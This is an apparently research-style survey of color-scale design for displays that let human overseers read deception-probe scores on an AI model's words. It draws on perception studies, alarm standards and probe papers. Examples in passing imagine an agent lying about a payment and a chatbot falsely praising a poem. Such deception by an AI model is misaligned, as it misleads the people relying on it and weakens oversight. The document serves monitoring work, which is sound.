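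Viridis, which runs from dark purple through blue and green to yellow, is the best-known scale of this type. Van der Walt and Smith developed it for the Python plotting library Matplotlib, where it replaced a rainbow scale called jet as the default in version 2.0. The abstract of their 2015 talk, quoted in the blog post *using the new viridis colormap in r thanks to simon garnier* (2015), lists jet's faults: uneven steps, lightness that changes direction, and poor results for color-blind viewers. According to a comment by Cobeldick (2017) in a MATLAB version of the scale, the designers worked in CAM02-UCS, a newer color space than CIELAB.

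### Are features equally visible on a uniform scale?

Even steps in a color space are only useful if people can see small features equally well all along the scale. *Evaluating the Perceptual Uniformity of Color Sequences for Feature Discrimination* (Ware, Turton et al., 2017) tested this for seven color scales. Online participants saw a color ramp with 30 columns of fine stripes spread along its length. The stripes were strong at the bottom and faded toward the top, and participants clicked on the highest point in each column where they could still see them. The clicks showed the faintest visible stripes at 30 values along each scale. The researchers kept the data of 121 participants.

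Viridis was the most uniform of the seven, with only a slight loss of visibility at its dark end. Stripes were very hard to see in the green middle of the rainbow scale. But the most uniform scale doesn't always show the most detail. A gray scale with even steps in L\* revealed fainter stripes than viridis overall, probably because it covers the widest range of lightness. Two extended diverging scales, one from blue to orange and one a longer version of the common blue-to-red scale, revealed the faintest stripes and were also fairly uniform. However, the participants were looking for stripes and didn't have to say which of two colors stood for the higher value, which a diverging scale can make harder.

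Ware and colleagues had reason to doubt that color-difference formulas would predict their results, because the formulas come from experiments in which people compared large patches of color, one to three degrees of visual angle across. Something 10 millimeters wide on a screen 60 centimeters away covers about one degree, and most details in a map or a line of text are smaller. The eye also blurs color more than lightness. Kovesi cites measurements in which people became much worse at seeing stripes that differed only in hue above about three stripes per degree, and couldn't see them at all above eleven or twelve. Two colors with a large calculated difference (ΔE) may therefore be hard to tell apart in a small mark.

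Kovesi ignored hue in most scales and spaced the colors by lightness alone. *Measuring and Modeling the Feature Detection Threshold Functions of Colormaps* (Ware, Turton and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment, which tested nine scales with features of three sizes. Neither lightness alone nor standard CIELAB predicted what people could see. A version of CIELAB that gave less weight to a\* and b\* predicted the visibility of small features better. A developer can make the same change by multiplying Δa\* and Δb\* by numbers below 1 before calculating ΔE. The right numbers depend on the size of the colored marks, and nobody seems to have measured them for highlighted words.

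A scale with high average discriminative power can also have a weak spot, as in the example with four colors. In a slide presentation of the 2019 study, Jerry Yin suggested judging a scale by its lowest discriminative power instead of its mean. This seems right for a probe display, since the weak spot could be at the threshold. Yin also noted that the thermal scale, which had the highest discriminative power, was confusing to read.

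### Which ΔE?

Color scientists revised the 1976 ΔE formula in 1994 and 2000 to correct for places where CIELAB is uneven. Recent measurements favor the revisions. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2026), eight people each picked the odd one out of three colored blobs about 12,000 times, with all colors at the same luminance. The smallest differences they could detect were close to the predictions of the 1994 and 2000 formulas but bore little resemblance to those of the 1976 formula.

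Kovesi had preferred the 1976 formula because the 2000 version's correction for vivid colors seemed wrong for fine detail. Hong and colleagues didn't test fine detail, so the two views are compatible. They also didn't test differences in lightness, which matter most in a sequential scale.

Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) included lightness in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*. For each of 35 colors, they asked eight people to adjust the color of a large disk until it looked clearly different in kind from that of the ring around it, not just detectably different. The 2000 formula was good at predicting which colors needed large changes and which needed small ones, but less good at predicting the direction in which a color could change most before it looked different.

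The formula did worst on grays. People accepted a range of colors around each gray that was about three times as large, by volume, as the formula predicted, and the gap was widest for light grays. The black outline between disk and ring may have made differences in lightness harder to see. If the result holds for highlighted text, a pale gray scale that is uniform according to the formula would have too little contrast at its light end. Most harmless words fall at that end when a display uses dark marks for high scores.

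The choice of formula matters less for a sequential scale whose lightness changes steadily than for a scale that relies on hue. With any formula, colors are unreliable for reading exact values, because screens vary and neighboring colors change how a color looks. An overseer who needs the exact value should be able to see the number.

### When most scores are low

*D* and *U* describe the colormap alone, as if the data used every part of it equally. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) also accounts for the data. It multiplies the speed of the colormap at each point's value by how steeply the data change at that point. The mean of these products over the image is the new discriminative power, and their variance is the new uniformity. When the data rise steadily from one side of the image to the other, the new measures rank scales almost exactly as the old ones do.

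The rankings change when the data are less regular. The researchers compared eight colormaps on nine datasets, including ocean temperatures and artificial noise. A multicolored diverging scale called spectral had the second-highest discriminative power by the old measure, but it dropped considerably on noise whose values were mostly in a narrow range, because few of those values fell in the parts of the scale where its color changes fastest.

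Probe scores may be crowded in the same way, because most tokens should score low if deception is rare. If scores for innocent traffic follow the normal distribution assumed earlier, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of those tokens fall between −3 and −1, a quarter of the scale from −4 to +4. Real scores may be distributed differently, so a developer should plot them before choosing colors.

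However, it would be a mistake to choose the scale that scores best on this traffic. A simplified version of the new measure weights the speed of each step in the four-color example by the share of innocent tokens that fall within it. The even scale scores 40 and the uneven one about 46, because almost three quarters of the tokens fall within the uneven scale's fast first step. The measure would therefore rank the uneven scale higher, even though that scale hides the threshold. The full measure can be limited to a chosen part of an image, and for triage a developer should apply it to passages with scores near the threshold.

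The new measure also has little direct evidence behind it. The researchers compared it with published results from two map-reading experiments and ran no experiment of their own. They expected people to make smaller errors in estimating values when discriminative power was higher, but errors and discriminative power both rose as the patterns got finer. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing colormaps on the same data than to comparing different datasets.

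Histogram equalization, an older way to deal with crowded data, spaces the colors so that each covers the same number of data points, which amounts to coloring by percentile. It can reveal details that a uniform scale hides. *A Testing Environment for Continuous Colormaps* (Nardini, Chen and colleagues, 2020) includes a test surface with several dips in the middle that are less than a hundredth as deep as the full range of the data. An uneven colormap clearly shows the shape of these dips, which are invisible with a uniformly spaced one.

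Giving common values more contrast leaves less for rare ones. The table applies the gray scale with a total ΔE of 60 to the assumed innocent traffic. The last column is a compromise that places each score halfway between its position on the fixed range and its percentile.

| Change in raw score | ΔE, fixed range | ΔE, histogram equalization | ΔE, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 to −1.5 (both harmless) | 3.8 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
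| +1.0 to +4.0 (threshold to top of scale) | 22.5 | 0.1 | 11.3 |

*Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* warns that histogram equalization can exaggerate noise and hide weak structures in less common ranges. The paper's own, gentler method measures how much visible change each range of values produces, then gives more of the colormap to the ranges that produce little, while keeping part of the spacing even.

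The fixed range is therefore still better for triage. A researcher might switch to an equalized view, but that view would need its own legend with unevenly spaced numbers. In the example, −2 would be in the middle of the legend, and all the scores from 0 to +4 would occupy the last 2%.

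## How far do rainbow scales mislead?

Rainbow scales make it harder to see which of two scores is higher and by how much, but they can help people recognize overall patterns. The evidence comes from maps, medical images and artificial patterns, and nobody seems to have tested a rainbow scale on probe scores. Most of the argument is about jet, which runs from dark blue through cyan, green and yellow to dark red. Such scales were once the default in MATLAB and much other scientific software, so a developer who copies old plotting code may still get one.

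### Jet on a probe display

In MATLAB's version of jet, pure blue, cyan, yellow and pure red are at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of the scale. The table shows the colors when jet covers raw scores from −4 to +4, with the threshold at +1.0 as before.

| Raw score | Color | Lightness (L\*) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | dark blue | 13 |
| −3 | blue | 32 |
| −1 | cyan | 91 |
| 0 | light green | 91 |
| +1 (threshold) | yellow | 97 |
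| +3 | red | 53 |
| +4 | dark red | 25 |

In *The misuse of colour in science communication*, Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) argue that scientists should stop using rainbow scales. Like Kovesi, they object that the colors have no natural order. On this display, lightness increases up to the threshold and then decreases, so a word scored −3 would look the same in a grayscale printout as one scored about +3.8.

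Yellow is the lightest color in jet and attracts the eye most, but it isn't at the top of the scale. Scientific American notes in an article about the cividis color scale that map readers often mistake yellow for a peak. On a dark screen, a word that barely reached the threshold could stand out more than one scoring +4.

The flat stretch in the greens falls just below the threshold here, and lightness changes by only 6 units between scores of −1 and +1. With the innocent traffic assumed earlier, about 16% of tokens would score in that range. These are the harmless tokens that an overseer is most likely to confuse with flagged ones.

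Jet's false edges at cyan and yellow may matter less for words than for maps, since neighboring tokens often have very different scores anyway. They matter more if the display smooths the scores. Suppose the smoothed score is +3, every later token scores −2, and the display uses He and colleagues' smoothing rule, which gives each new score a weight of one tenth. The color would fade from red to yellow over about five tokens, pass through green to cyan by about the fifteenth, and then turn blue. An overseer could easily mistake this gradual decline for three separate passages.

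To measure the overall distortion, Crameri and colleagues add up the color differences along the scale and compare the running total with a straight line. For jet, the total departs from the line by more than 7% of the data range at some points. On a scale from −4 to +4, that is almost 0.6, enough to make a harmless score of +0.5 appear to pass the threshold. The exact figure depends on the color-difference formula, and the paper names the 2000 version but prints the 1976 equation.

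These facts about the scale don't show how many mistakes people make with it. Neither does an influential 2007 article that called rainbow scales harmful. Its evidence was example images and a count of how often published papers used rainbows, and it reported no experiment with viewers.

### Searching for problem areas

The clearest experimental evidence of harm comes from medicine. Where blood exerts little friction on an artery wall, dangerous deposits are more likely to form. Software can simulate this friction and show it as colors on a patient's arteries. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011) asked 21 medical students to find every low-friction region in six such images. One group saw a rainbow scale, and the other saw a diverging scale that ran from red through white to black. Each student saw some arteries as flat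 diagrams and others as rotatable 3D models. Imaging specialists supplied the correct answers.

Students with the diverging scale found about 47% more of the regions in the flat diagrams than students with the rainbow scale, and 82% more in the 3D models. Across both groups, students found 77% of the regions in the flat diagrams and 56% in the 3D models. If the groups were about the same size, the rainbow group found roughly 60% in the flat diagrams and 40% in the 3D models, while the diverging group found roughly 90% and 70%.

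Nearly all the mistakes were misses. The students wrongly marked only six regions in the experiment, and both color scales produced some of those errors. The study is therefore evidence that a rainbow scale can make people miss problems, but not that it causes false alarms. It is also a weak test for false alarms, because the arteries contained 17 to 25 real targets on average, whereas most responses an overseer reads may contain none.

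The two scales also differed in more than the number of hues. Borkin and colleagues chose a diverging scale that used red for the regions of greatest interest. A standard rainbow colors low values blue, and doctors and researchers interviewed earlier had suggested reversing it so that low friction would be red. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the most eye-catching color to the values that mattered most. Overseers usually look for high probe scores, which jet already colors red, so jet might impair their reading less than the rainbow did in this study.

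The rainbow group didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. Their ratings of how easy the task was and how confident they were that they had found everything didn't differ significantly from the other group's. They finished each flat diagram sooner, averaging 47 seconds instead of 65, but found fewer regions, and their time per region was about the same. In the interviews, nine of the ten doctors and researchers had preferred the rainbow, partly because they were used to it.

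Even with the best combination, flat diagrams with the diverging scale, students missed some regions. These were mostly the smallest ones, with values close to the white midpoint between low and normal. Borderline probe scores would also look faint on a diverging scale that turned white at the threshold.

### Comparing and averaging values

Rainbows also do badly when people judge how far apart two values are. *Rainbows Revisited* (Reda and Szafir, 2020) cites a 2018 experiment by Liu and Heer in which people judged the distances between patches of color and were generally inaccurate with jet, a rainbow scale. Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues tested climate scientists in *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists' Objective and Subjective Performance* (2018). The scientists judged differences in magnitude significantly more accurately with scales whose lightness changed in one direction,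 but these scales had no advantage for comparing spatial patterns. Despite their experience with rainbow maps at work, the scientists did poorly with the rainbow on the magnitude task, yet they liked it best and felt most confident and accurate with it.

Estimating an average from colors is a different task. In *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps on Ensembles of DMRI Tubes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed 24 people 3D images of nerve fibers in the brain. The color along each fiber showed how strongly water diffused in one direction there. Participants estimated the average for a group of fibers by moving a slider to the matching color on the legend. Each person did this 12 times with each of six scales, including a gray scale, two diverging scales and a rainbow with the same lightness throughout.

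The choice of scale didn't significantly affect the size of the errors. But with the equal-lightness rainbow, more than half the answers were too high in each of the 12 ranges of values the researchers tested. A scale can bias answers upward without increasing the average error, because an answer 0.05 too high counts the same as one 0.05 too low. The researchers didn't explain the bias, but they advised against using that rainbow for averages.

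An overseer who estimates a passage's average score from its colors is doing a similar task, and a tendency to guess high would make harmless passages look worse. However, the result may not apply to jet, because the rainbow in the brain study had constant lightness and so lacked the bright yellow and dark ends that make jet confusing. Participants also differed from one another much more than the scales did, which suggests that practice or care may matter more than color for this task.

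### When many hues help

*Rainbows Revisited* describes a task in which rainbow scales did best. The 180 online participants saw sets of four colored patterns and had to pick the one in each set that came from a slightly different random process than the other three. Even patterns from the same process varied randomly, so participants had to compare whole images instead of checking one spot.

| Type of scale | Correct answers |
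|---|---|
| Rainbow (three scales, including jet) | 69.1% |
| Sequential, several hues (such as viridis) | 67.4% |
| Diverging | 66.2% |
| Sequential, one hue | 63.3% |

Reda and Szafir think people did better when they could divide the patterns into named areas, such as "the red patch" or "the green ring". To estimate how many distinctly named colors a scale contains, Reda and Szafir split it into eight steps and added up a measure of how likely people are to give the colors at the two ends of each step different names. Viridis scores 2.75 and jet about 4.8. This score predicted accuracy better than the type of scale did.

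The benefit is small, though, and doesn't require a rainbow. Plasma, a sequential scale from blue through purple and orange to yellow, rises steadily in lightness and has a name score of 3.44. People were right 68.6% of the time with plasma, half a percentage point below the average for the three rainbows. A developer who wants nameable colors can therefore get most of the benefit from a scale with a natural order.

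Reda and Szafir expected rainbows to make people see differences that weren't there. They ran a second experiment with 60 people in which half the sets contained no odd pattern, and participants could answer that they saw no difference. Scales with more nameable colors helped people find real differences and didn't measurably increase false positives. Only cool-warm, a diverging scale from blue to red, produced significantly more false positives than viridis. Bajwa and Poesio color their tokens in red and blue, so replacing jet with a diverging scale like theirs may not reduce false positives.

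But the participants knew that half the sets contained no difference. An overseer doesn't know the base rate, and it may be far below 50%. Also, a false positive in this experiment meant wrongly judging that two processes differed. A participant who saw a false edge could still answer correctly, because the edge would appear in all four images. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a false boundary in a single response would make an overseer suspicious.

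### What the extra colors hide

Reda's later study, *Rainbow Colormaps*, shows a drawback of rainbow scales that the first experiments couldn't detect. This time each set had six patterns, two of them odd. One differed in its overall layout, and the other had the same layout but differed in its small, faint, bean-shaped features. Reda first adjusted the two differences so that, when only one was present, people using viridis found either about equally often. The 68 participants could choose only one pattern, so their choices showed which difference was more noticeable.

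With jet, 87.2% of the correct choices were the pattern with a different layout. The figure was 77.8% for a blue-to-orange diverging scale, 59.6% for viridis and 50.2% for a plain blue scale. Strong boundaries between colors seem to draw attention away from small changes within a color.

To predict this bias, Reda grouped neighboring colors that people tend to call by the same name, then multiplied the number of groups by the average color difference between them. Jet has six groups with an average difference of 132.2, which gives a score of 793. Viridis has four groups and scores 409, and the blue scale has two and scores 148. The bias grew with the number of hues across three versions of another scale, cubehelix, that had nearly the same steady rise in lightness. So jet's uneven lightness isn't the only cause, and a scale with many hues will have some of the same bias even if its lightness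 rises steadily.

People found fewer odd patterns overall with the blue scale, so it did not solve the problem. The small features in jet may also have been visible to anyone who looked for them, since participants had to choose one pattern and could have picked the more obvious one.

*Rainbow Colormaps* also tested whether people could use two scales together. Seventy people could switch between the blue scale and the blue-to-orange one with a key press, and each set had only one odd pattern. Half of them hardly ever switched. Those who switched often were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the others, and spent longer on each set (23.3 seconds, compared with 16.4). Since people chose whether to switch, some of the gap in accuracy probably reflects effort. But frequent switchers were also more likely to end up on the scale that suited the pattern, which suggests they learned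 what each scale was good for.

### Does Turbo fix the problem?

Turbo is a rainbow scale that Google published in 2019 as a replacement for jet. Its lightness changes more smoothly, which should reduce false edges, and it keeps jet's many nameable colors. Someone who has to look at whole patterns and wants a rainbow can reasonably prefer Turbo to jet.

Turbo doesn't solve the problem of order, because its lightness rises toward the middle and falls again, so a very low score and a very high one are both dark. Crameri and colleagues think its sequence of hues is orderly enough but reject it because its lightness is uneven. In Reda and Szafir's first experiment, Turbo was the least accurate of the three rainbows, although all three were more accurate than most other scales. Its smoother lightness therefore brought no visible benefit in the task that suits rainbows best, and nobody seems to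 have tested whether it reduces errors in ranking scores.

*Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (2023) defends rainbows more generally, arguing that visualization experts have turned the advice against them into dogma. A 2024 conference page for the article adds that designers can avoid the uneven hues and erratic lightness of classic rainbows, and make a "color ruler" by placing hues at important values.

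Jet happens to do this in the probe example because its yellow falls exactly on the threshold. Words just below it are yellow-green and words just above it are yellow-orange. But if the developer extended the range to run from −4 to +6, yellow would move to +2.25 and a score at the threshold would be green. An overseer who had learned that green meant harmless would then overlook flagged words. A color change at the threshold is useful only if the developer makes sure it stays there when the range changes.

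### Which of these tasks does an overseer do?

Rainbow scales help overseers read an exact score from the legend, since a distinctive hue is easier to find there than one shade of blue among many. Reda and Szafir also mention an early experiment in which scales with varying lightness, such as rainbows, reduced the errors that neighboring colors cause. But an overseer who needs an exact score can hover to see the number.

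Ranking is more common. Safety staff decide which response to open first, and researchers look for the words that raised a score. Both need to see at a glance which color means more, and the experiments on distances and magnitudes suggest that rainbow scales make this harder. These results probably carry over to probe scores fairly well, because participants compared individual colors or values and didn't need to know the subject.

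Large outliers are easier to spot than small ones. On jet, a word at +4 among words at −2 would be dark red among blues, and few people would miss it. But the artery study and Reda's study of bean-shaped features both suggest that people may miss small differences on a rainbow scale, such as a word at +1.2 among words at +0.7. Neither study used text, where each mark has a clear edge and people read the words in order, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

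The case for many hues is strongest when researchers need to judge an overall pattern, such as whether high scores cluster at the start of responses or spread through them, especially across several long transcripts shown side by side as small heatmaps. Even then, plasma would be a sensible first choice. The display could offer a rainbow as a second view for researchers who still want one, with a scale of steadily changing lightness as the default, since many people will never switch.

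## Which colors should mark high scores, low scores and the threshold?

A sequential scale that fades into the page background at the low end suits most detector scores, but it needs a separate mark for the threshold. A diverging scale adds a second hue for low scores, which implies that a low score is evidence of something. A banded scale uses a few flat colors instead of a gradient.

The table shows the same scores in all three schemes, with the threshold at +1.0 as before. The sequential and diverging scales cover raw scores from −4 to +4, and the percentages show how strong the color is. The bands are uncolored below the threshold, amber from +1 and red from +3.

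| Raw score | Sequential, one hue | Diverging, white at +1 | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 (typical innocent token) | 25% | blue, 60% | none |
| +0.9 | 61% | blue, 2% | none |
| +1.1 | 64% | red, 3% | amber |
| +2.9 | 86% | red, 63% | amber |
| +3.1 | 89% | red, 70% | red |
| +4.0 | 100% | red, 100% | red |

The sequential scale keeps the order and spacing of the scores, but few people could see the step from 61% to 64% at the threshold. The diverging scale changes hue at the threshold, but both hues are almost white there, so the change is also hard to see. It also colors a typical innocent token a fairly strong blue. The bands make the threshold obvious, but they give +2.9 the same color as +1.1 and a different color from +3.1.

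### When a midpoint means something

*Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations* (Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues, 2018) repeats the usual advice that diverging color scales are for data with a meaningful midpoint, such as a neutral value or an average. A deception score has at least three possible midpoints: a raw score of zero, the average score of innocent traffic, and the threshold.

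The meaning of a raw score of zero depends on how the developer trained the probe. Bajwa and Poesio shift the training activations to an average of zero and then fit their logistic regression without a bias term, so a token with exactly average activations scores zero. Their training set has equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, which puts zero halfway between the average honest example and the average deceptive one. But those examples are short, unfinished statements of fact, and zero may not be halfway between honest and deceptive text in a long conversation about car insurance. Bajwa and Poesio warn that no threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. With the simpler difference-of-averages method, every token could fall on the same side of zero.

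The color scale should be centered on the threshold, because only the threshold separates the scores that the system flags from those it lets through. The average score of innocent traffic is easier to define, but a scale centered there colors about half of all innocent tokens red.

A raw score of +0.5 is below the threshold but unusual, since about one token in 160 scores higher on the innocent traffic assumed earlier. The table shows the color of a token with this score under each midpoint, with full blue fixed at −4 and full red at +4.

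| Midpoint, drawn white | Color of the token at +0.5 | Innocent tokens that turn red |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent average (−2) | red, 42% | 50% |
| Raw zero | red, 13% | 2.3% |
| Threshold (+1) | blue, 10% | 0.1% |

In an innocent response of 200 tokens, the first scale would turn about 100 tokens red, the second about five, and the third usually none. An overseer who takes red to mean "suspicious" would get a very different impression from each, although the probe's output is the same.

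Centering the color scale on the threshold makes each unit of raw score add 33% of full color above the threshold but only 20% below it. Karny and colleagues' rescaling could create a similar mismatch. The developer could make the steps equal by extending the top of the range to +6, but then a score of +4 would reach only 60% of full red.

### Does blue mean honest?

The caption to Bajwa and Poesio's token heatmap describes red as more deceptive and blue as more honest. These labels fit the training data, in which a system prompt told the model to be either honest or deceptive. But on new text, a low score may only mean that the probe found no sign of deception.

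Bajwa and Poesio's results on roleplaying scenarios show that a low score can be weak evidence of honesty. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest responses, their best probe flagged only 7.8% of the deceptive ones, and the other four flagged between 1.1% and 4.9%. A diverging scale centered at that threshold, with blue for low scores, would color more than 92% of the deceptive responses blue.

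If 1% of responses are deceptive, an overseer who knows only this should be 99% confident that a given response is honest. At that rate, 99.07% of the responses that the best probe doesn't flag are honest, so a blue mark should raise the overseer's confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An even lower score might raise it a little more, but the AUROC was 0.706, so a random deceptive response scored below a random honest one about 29% of the time.

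Bajwa and Poesio used a small model, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did far better on the same scenarios with a larger model. But better probes can fail in the same way, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did when the user was a free customer.

Two hues are reasonable when low scores indicate a distinct property. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probe learned to distinguish risky situations from everyday ones, such as planning a park, so a low score at least suggests an everyday situation. Karny and colleagues used prompts expressing each trait and its opposite, so a negative empathy score can mean coldness. For deception or harm, it's safer to leave low scores uncolored and label that end of the legend "not detected".

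Green would be even more misleading than blue, because people associate it with safety. *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care* describes an operating-room screen that marks normal readings green, marginal ones yellow and abnormal ones red. Green is justified there because doctors know the normal range for blood pressure, but nobody has established a range of probe scores in which a model is honest.

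### Darker means more

A sequential color scale has to get either darker or lighter as scores rise. On a light background, people expect darker colors to mean larger quantities, even when the legend shows the reverse.

Schloss and colleagues showed 30 people colored grids of invented data about alien animal sightings and asked whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. The legend assigned dark colors to larger numbers in half the trials and light colors to larger numbers in the other half. People answered 97% of the questions correctly, but they were faster when dark colors represented larger numbers.

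A color scale that runs in the wrong direction causes more trouble when people are busy. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (Kim, Chinni and colleagues, 2026) used the same task, but about half of the participants also had to watch a stream of phone messages and "like" any that mentioned a pet. Doing both at once is closer to the work of an overseer who watches several agents.

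When people had unlimited time and no messages to watch, whether dark or light colors meant higher values made no significant difference to accuracy. People who were also watching messages had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when dark meant more. The evidence that watching messages widened the gap was only just statistically significant. In another experiment, which gave people 1.75 seconds to answer, those watching messages ran out of time less often when dark meant more, provided the legend had "greater" at the top. A probe display should therefore put high scores at the top of its legend.

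Some popular color scales, such as viridis, give low scores dark colors by default. On a white page of mostly innocent text, nearly every word would be dark, and an overseer who hadn't read the legend could think the whole page was suspicious. The developer can avoid this by reversing the scale.

### Dark mode

Many overseers will read transcripts on a dark screen, and the background can change which end of a color scale looks like "more". Schloss and colleagues explain that when a scale fades into the background, its faint end looks transparent and its other end looks solid, and people expect solid colors to mean more. People also expect darker colors to mean more. These expectations agree on a white page, where the solid end is dark, but conflict on a black page, where the solid end is light.

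To predict how strongly a scale will seem to fade, Schloss and colleagues draw a straight line in CIELAB from the background to the color that contrasts most with it. They then measure how far the scale's colors lie from that line:

opacity variation index = log(*z* + 1)

Here *z* is the root mean square of those distances. A low index means the scale looks like one color at varying opacity. Across the four scales in the first experiment, the index predicted how much faster people responded when darker colors meant larger values, though four scales is a small sample for such a test.

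A second experiment, also with 30 people, used scales that each blended two of three colors (black, white and blue), shown on backgrounds of all three. When a scale faded into a dark background, people were faster if *light* meant more.

Text heatmaps often fade in this way because developers give every word the same tint and vary its opacity with the score. This works in both light and dark mode. With a red tint, the highlight on a low-scoring word is almost white on a white page and almost black on a black one, and the highlight on a high-scoring word is solid red on either.

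A fixed scale from pale pink to dark red causes problems when the developer switches the page to a black background, because the harmless words become the brightest and the suspicious ones recede. Overseers might still correctly read darker red as a higher score. In *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics* (Zimnicki, Tseng and colleagues, 2023), 1,723 people viewed color grids and smooth maps without legends. With single-hue red and blue scales, people consistently took the darker side to have the larger numbers, on both white and black backgrounds.

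Results for viridis and plasma were less predictable. With grids, which resemble separately colored words more than smooth maps do, people chose the darker side more often than chance in every condition except a black background with a balanced mix of low and high values. A legend is therefore especially important for these scales in dark mode.

### What red means

Red attracts attention and suggests danger, which is useful for marking something urgent but wasted on a score that is only above average. To avoid this, regulators in medicine and aviation reserve red for alarms that need a fast response.

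Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical alarms, 60601-1-8 (IEC, 2006), an alarm's priority depends on how bad the harm could be and how soon it could begin.

| Possible result if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | high | high | medium |
| Reversible injury | high | medium | low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | medium | low | low, or no alarm |

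High-priority lights flash red, medium-priority lights flash yellow more slowly, and low-priority lights are a steady cyan or yellow. The standard also suggests adding one, two or three exclamation marks, which would help overseers who confuse red with green. In an older alarm standard, ISO (1992), red means an emergency that needs an immediate response, and flashing yellow means an abnormal condition that needs a prompt one.

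The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, has similar rules for airliner cockpits. It requires red for warnings, amber or yellow for cautions, and any color except red or green for advisories. It also limits other uses of red, amber and yellow. In definitions quoted by DOT (2013), the US Department of Transportation, a warning means that the crew must respond immediately, and a caution means that they must know at once but can respond later.

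Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Updating Flight Crew Alerting Standards* (2009) reports that the changes were meant to reduce errors that occur when these colors have other uses. In EASA's *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011), a European consultation on the same changes, a commenter objected that there was no evidence that Airbus's color scheme caused such confusion.

These standards reflect agreed practice, not experimental results, and they don't apply to probe displays. But they tie red to the response required, which a probe score alone can't determine. Suppose an agent lies about a payment it is about to make, a chatbot falsely praises a poem, and both responses score +3. Overseers may need to block the first immediately and do nothing about the second. A developer who wants red to mean "act now" must therefore base it on both the score and what the model can do, and use another hue, such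 as purple, for the ordinary heatmap.

People can misread even familiar alarm colors. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) had 22 intensive-care nurses use a monitor that displays an AI's risk score from 0 to 100. All of them could check the score, but only 73% correctly confirmed the severity of an alarm. The researchers traced errors partly to a change in the colors. The nurses' previous system used red, yellow and cyan for the three severity levels, while the new one used red, flashing yellow and steady yellow. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many errors the change caused. Still, a company with several monitoring tools should give each color the same meaning in all of them.

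Traffic-light colors also conflict with the expectation that darker means more. *Designing Dynamic Stacked Bar Charts for Alarm Semantic Levels* lists typical lightness values of 56 for green, 80 for yellow and 41 for red, so the warning color is lighter than the normal one. If normal words are left uncolored on a white page, the sequence becomes 100, 80 and 41, and the colors darken as the alarm level rises. On a black page, yellow is still brighter than red, so the exclamation marks would be useful.

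### Bands or continuous color?

Bands should be quick to read because an overseer only has to recognize a few colors rather than estimate a position on a scale. They also lose less information than one might expect, since people can't read exact values from continuous color. But there is little evidence on how much time bands save with detector scores, and the nurses' mistakes show that people can misread colors even when the legend is short.

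The main drawback of color bands is that they can make a small change in score look bigger than a large one. On the cardiac monitor, scores from 41 to 70 are yellow and scores from 71 to 100 are red. A one-point rise from 70 to 71 therefore changes the color, but a 29-point rise from 41 to 70 doesn't.

Small, meaningless changes in a probe score can change the color in a banded display. Suppose that rewording a response without changing its meaning shifts its score by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A response at +0.9 would cross the threshold of +1.0 in about 37% of rewordings. Each crossing would turn a banded display from no color to amber, while a continuous one would barely change.

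A sharp change of color is justified where the required action changes. If the system flags every score above +1, someone has to review a response that scores +1.1 but not one that scores +0.9, even though the evidence is almost the same. The number of color bands should therefore match the number of actions. Safety staff who can let a response pass, review it or block it need three bands, and a fourth would add a color change where the action stays the same.

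Researchers who want to know which words raised a score need the continuous scale, because bands hide everything below the threshold and most differences above it. The display can still show the threshold by outlining or underlining each token that exceeds it. For whole responses, a developer could copy the cardiac monitor, which prints the score as a number and colors only the border around it. An overseer would then see which band the score falls in and how close it is to the edge of that band.

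## How accurately do people read colors laid over words?

People read the colors in a text heatmap fairly well, but two words with the same color can seem to have different scores because one is longer, more emotive or next to a darker word. The evidence comes from heatmaps that show how much each word influenced a model's decision. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on probe scores, but they are displayed the same way, with a graded color behind each word.

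### Rating randomly colored words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 short English review sentences to 50 crowdworkers. They told the participants that an AI was judging whether each review was positive or negative, and that redder words had influenced it more. They had actually colored the words at random, from white to pure red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the colors were random, any link between the ratings and the words themselves had to come from the reader.

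The researchers analyzed the 7,500 ratings with a mixed model, which treats each rating as a rounded version of a continuous score:

score = *f*₁(color strength) + *f*₂(word length) + *f*₃(sentence length) + … + terms for each participant and sentence

The model fits a smooth curve for every *f*, so an effect can rise and then fall. The participant terms account for people who give high ratings to everything.

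Color strength had by far the largest effect, which is reassuring. But five other factors also had significant effects:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger colored area, which probably explains the rise.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a longer sentence makes people expect a wider range of reds, so they hold back from the highest ratings.
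- **Order.** Ratings crept up over the 150 sentences, perhaps because people left room at first for stronger colors to come.
- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- **Rank.** A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were redder.

Some participants explained their reasoning in comments. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why punctuation would matter. Another gave "Best" a 2 because its pink was lighter than the reds around it.

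Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking AI. They ran a third version with 60 people, English reviews, and colors from integrated gradients, a real method for estimating each word's influence.

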